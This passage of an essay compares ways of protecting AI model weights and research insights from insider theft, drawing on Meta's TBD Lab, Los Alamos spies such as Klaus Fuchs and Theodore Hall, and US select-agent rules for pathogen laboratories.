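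An open laboratory may lose more productivity than a secretive one under the same secrecy rules, since its researchers rely more on informal collaboration. But it can limit the loss by applying the rules to few people. Suppose that 30 of a laboratory's 600 researchers work on a closed project, and that the rules make each of them 20 percent less productive. The laboratory loses the equivalent of six researchers, or 1 percent of its research staff. If the rules applied to everyone, it would lose the equivalent of 120. These figures are invented, and they exclude the loss to the other 570 researchers, who can no longer consult their 30 colleagues freely.

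### Meta's TBD Lab

Meta set up a separate team of this kind, TBD Lab, in 2025 to build its most advanced models. According to The Star's *Meta's TBD Lab research unit has 'a few dozen' researchers and engineers* (2025), TBD Lab is one of four groups in Meta Superintelligence Labs, alongside FAIR and two groups that work on products and infrastructure.

A journalist who visited that year reported in Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab* that the team sat near Zuckerberg's desk, in a separate area that required a special badge. He saw a couple of dozen researchers there, along with whiteboards that might have shown plans for the next model, though he could not make them out. Under RAND's level-three rules for insights, staff would not leave such material unattended on a whiteboard.

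A locked office keeps colleagues from overhearing a team's conversations, but it doesn't stop them from logging in to the team's servers. Published descriptions of TBD Lab cover its desks, badges and staff, but not who can copy its weights, so they show that the team is separate without showing whether its weights are stored separately.

Meta also staffed the team largely from outside. PYMNTS's *Meta's New TBD Lab to Lead Development of Next Llama* reports that it included at least 18 researchers from OpenAI, several from Google and nine employees from Meta's own infrastructure teams. Many members had therefore already worked at companies that keep their main models closed. Staffing a closed project with such people may be easier than asking researchers who joined FAIR so they could publish to work under new rules.

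Zuckerberg gave a different reason for keeping the team small, telling Sources that he wanted the "smallest group of people who can fit the whole thing in their heads". A small team means fewer people could leak the model, but if each member understands the whole project, each can take all of that knowledge to a competitor, which RAND's compartments are meant to prevent.

The new team caused friction with FAIR. Sherwood News' *Tension emerges between Meta's AI teams* links this to the pay of the new recruits, some of whom received nine-figure offers, and to senior appointments that seemed to sideline LeCun. Shengjia Zhao was reportedly made chief scientist after threatening to return to OpenAI, so the closed team had trouble keeping its own people too. None of these complaints was about restricted access to rooms or files.

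FAIR's researchers did object to the extra review of their own papers that Meta introduced in the same year. The restrictions did not stay within the new team, which is a warning for anyone who hopes to keep a closed project separate. Meta may have had commercial reasons to tighten FAIR's rules anyway. But a laboratory that promises its other researchers they can go on publishing has to keep that promise after the closed project becomes its most valuable work.

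Superintelligence Labs later produced Muse Spark, and there is no known leak of the original model's weights. This is encouraging, but outsiders don't know who could copy the weights file, so they cannot tell how much the separation helped protect it.

### Los Alamos

The American government tried a different arrangement at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. It opened in 1943 with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as director, and the University of California managed it under contract. Many of its scientists came from universities and were used to discussing their work freely.

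General Leslie Groves, who ran the wider bomb programme, wanted each person to know only what their job required, a rule he called the heart of security in his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962). Oppenheimer thought the scientists needed to talk across groups to solve the problem, and the Los Alamos laboratory held a regular colloquium at which cleared scientists discussed the whole project. The army had also planned to make the scientists officers, but dropped the idea after some objected.

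In return for this freedom, the scientists accepted severe restrictions on contact with the outside world. Guards controlled the gates, censors read the mail, and residents used a post office box as their address. The arrangement probably helped the work. In the summer of 1944, the laboratory found that its first design for a plutonium bomb would not work, and it quickly moved much of its staff to a different design, implosion. That move must have been easier for people who already knew about each other's technical problems.

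The perimeter did not stop spies who had permission to be inside. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, arrived with the British mission in August 1944. He had already been passing secrets to the Soviet Union for about three years, but British security had cleared him and the Americans relied on its judgement. In 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the implosion bomb. He confessed in January 1950.

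Theodore Hall, an American physicist, joined the laboratory in 1944 at 18 and contacted Soviet intelligence that autumn. He later said he had feared an American monopoly on nuclear weapons. In motive, he was closer to someone who leaks a model on principle than to a spy who wants money, although he gave the secret to one government and not to the public. Prosecutors never charged him, and the public learned of his spying only in the 1990s, after the American government released decoded Soviet messages.

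Open discussion may have helped both men learn more than their jobs required, but it was not their only source. Fuchs worked on the theory of implosion, so he would have known a great deal even under Groves's rules. David Greenglass, a machinist who also spied for the Soviet Union, had a narrower job and could supply only rough sketches. Compartments therefore limit what some insiders can take, but they do little against someone whose work is central to the project.

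The comparison fails for an AI developer because the spies passed on know-how, the equivalent of algorithmic insights. The Soviet Union still had to build reactors, produce plutonium and make the design work, and it did not test a bomb until August 1949. Stolen weights, by contrast, are a finished product. But an AI laboratory can hold an open colloquium about a model without giving anyone in the audience a copy of the weights.

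Los Alamos also depended on wartime conditions. Its scientists believed they were racing Nazi Germany, and they accepted isolation for a limited time. An AI researcher who dislikes the rules can take a job at another company, perhaps for more money.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. A laboratory known for its openness could reveal a secret project in the same way if its best researchers on a subject suddenly stopped publishing.

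### Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens

Biologists have found a more lasting arrangement, in which many American universities publish research on dangerous bacteria and viruses but restrict access to the organisms themselves. Some also have secure rooms for classified work, which Volkov and colleagues suggest AI researchers might be able to share.

A 2002 US law requires laboratories that hold certain pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, to register with the federal government. The FBI checks each person who will have access against criminal and other databases. The laboratory keeps an inventory and must report any theft, loss or release. For the most dangerous agents, rules from 2012 also require the laboratory to assess whether each person is suitable and to keep monitoring them.

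Publishing the methods while locking up the material is the same division an open laboratory would make by releasing its papers and keeping its weights. This division has sometimes caused disputes. In December 2011, a government advisory board recommended leaving key details out of two papers on how bird flu could spread between mammals. The board changed its mind the following March after the scientists revised the papers, and both appeared in full that year. So even in a field that mostly restricts materials, people sometimes have to decide whether a method is too dangerous to publish.

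Official counts suggest that the physical controls work fairly well. *Monitoring Select Agent Theft, Loss and Release Reports in the United States* (Henkel et al., 2012) counted 727 reports to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from 2004 to 2010. Investigators confirmed no thefts and only one loss, during shipping. Most reports were of possible releases, which include spills and accidental exposure of staff. Eleven people caught infections in laboratories.

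AI developers have no comparable public count. Requiring them to report every suspected loss of weights would make it possible to compare open and closed laboratories, but they would have much more difficulty knowing when they had something to report.

The anthrax letters of 2001 show how the controls can fail. Someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and politicians, killing five people and infecting 17 others. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at an army research institute in Maryland. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. If the FBI was right, the attacker was an insider whose job gave him a legitimate reason to handle anthrax.

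The attack came before the 2002 law, so it does not directly test the present rules, and the institute was a military laboratory, not a university. Better vetting might have helped, since an expert panel concluded in 2011 that Ivins's psychiatric history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. But a background check can find only what someone has already recorded, and a person may become dangerous years after passing it.

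The FBI traced the spores to a flask in Ivins's care partly through their genetics, much as a developer might use a watermark to trace leaked weights. Other people had also used material from the flask, so the match did not identify the sender. In 2011 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the spores coming from the flask but could not prove it on its own.

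Inventories are best at detecting theft when a thief takes a whole container. In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing, and many FBI agents soon arrived. The laboratory could tell that the vials were gone, whatever had happened to them; Butler later said that he had destroyed them.

An inventory also covers only what people remember to include. In 2014 a scientist clearing out a cold room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health found six vials labelled as smallpox that had been there for decades. If a developer decides late to withhold a model, stray copies can be overlooked in the same way, and automatic backups can create more of them.

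A count of vials may not reveal a theft of bacteria, because a thief can take a tiny sample and grow more. But growing it takes equipment, skill and time, and the thief may damage the sample or become infected. A thief can copy a model's weight file perfectly in minutes, as many times as they like, and the original stays in place. A developer therefore needs to record who reads the weights and how much data leaves the servers, and to set automatic limits that stop a large transfer before it finishes.
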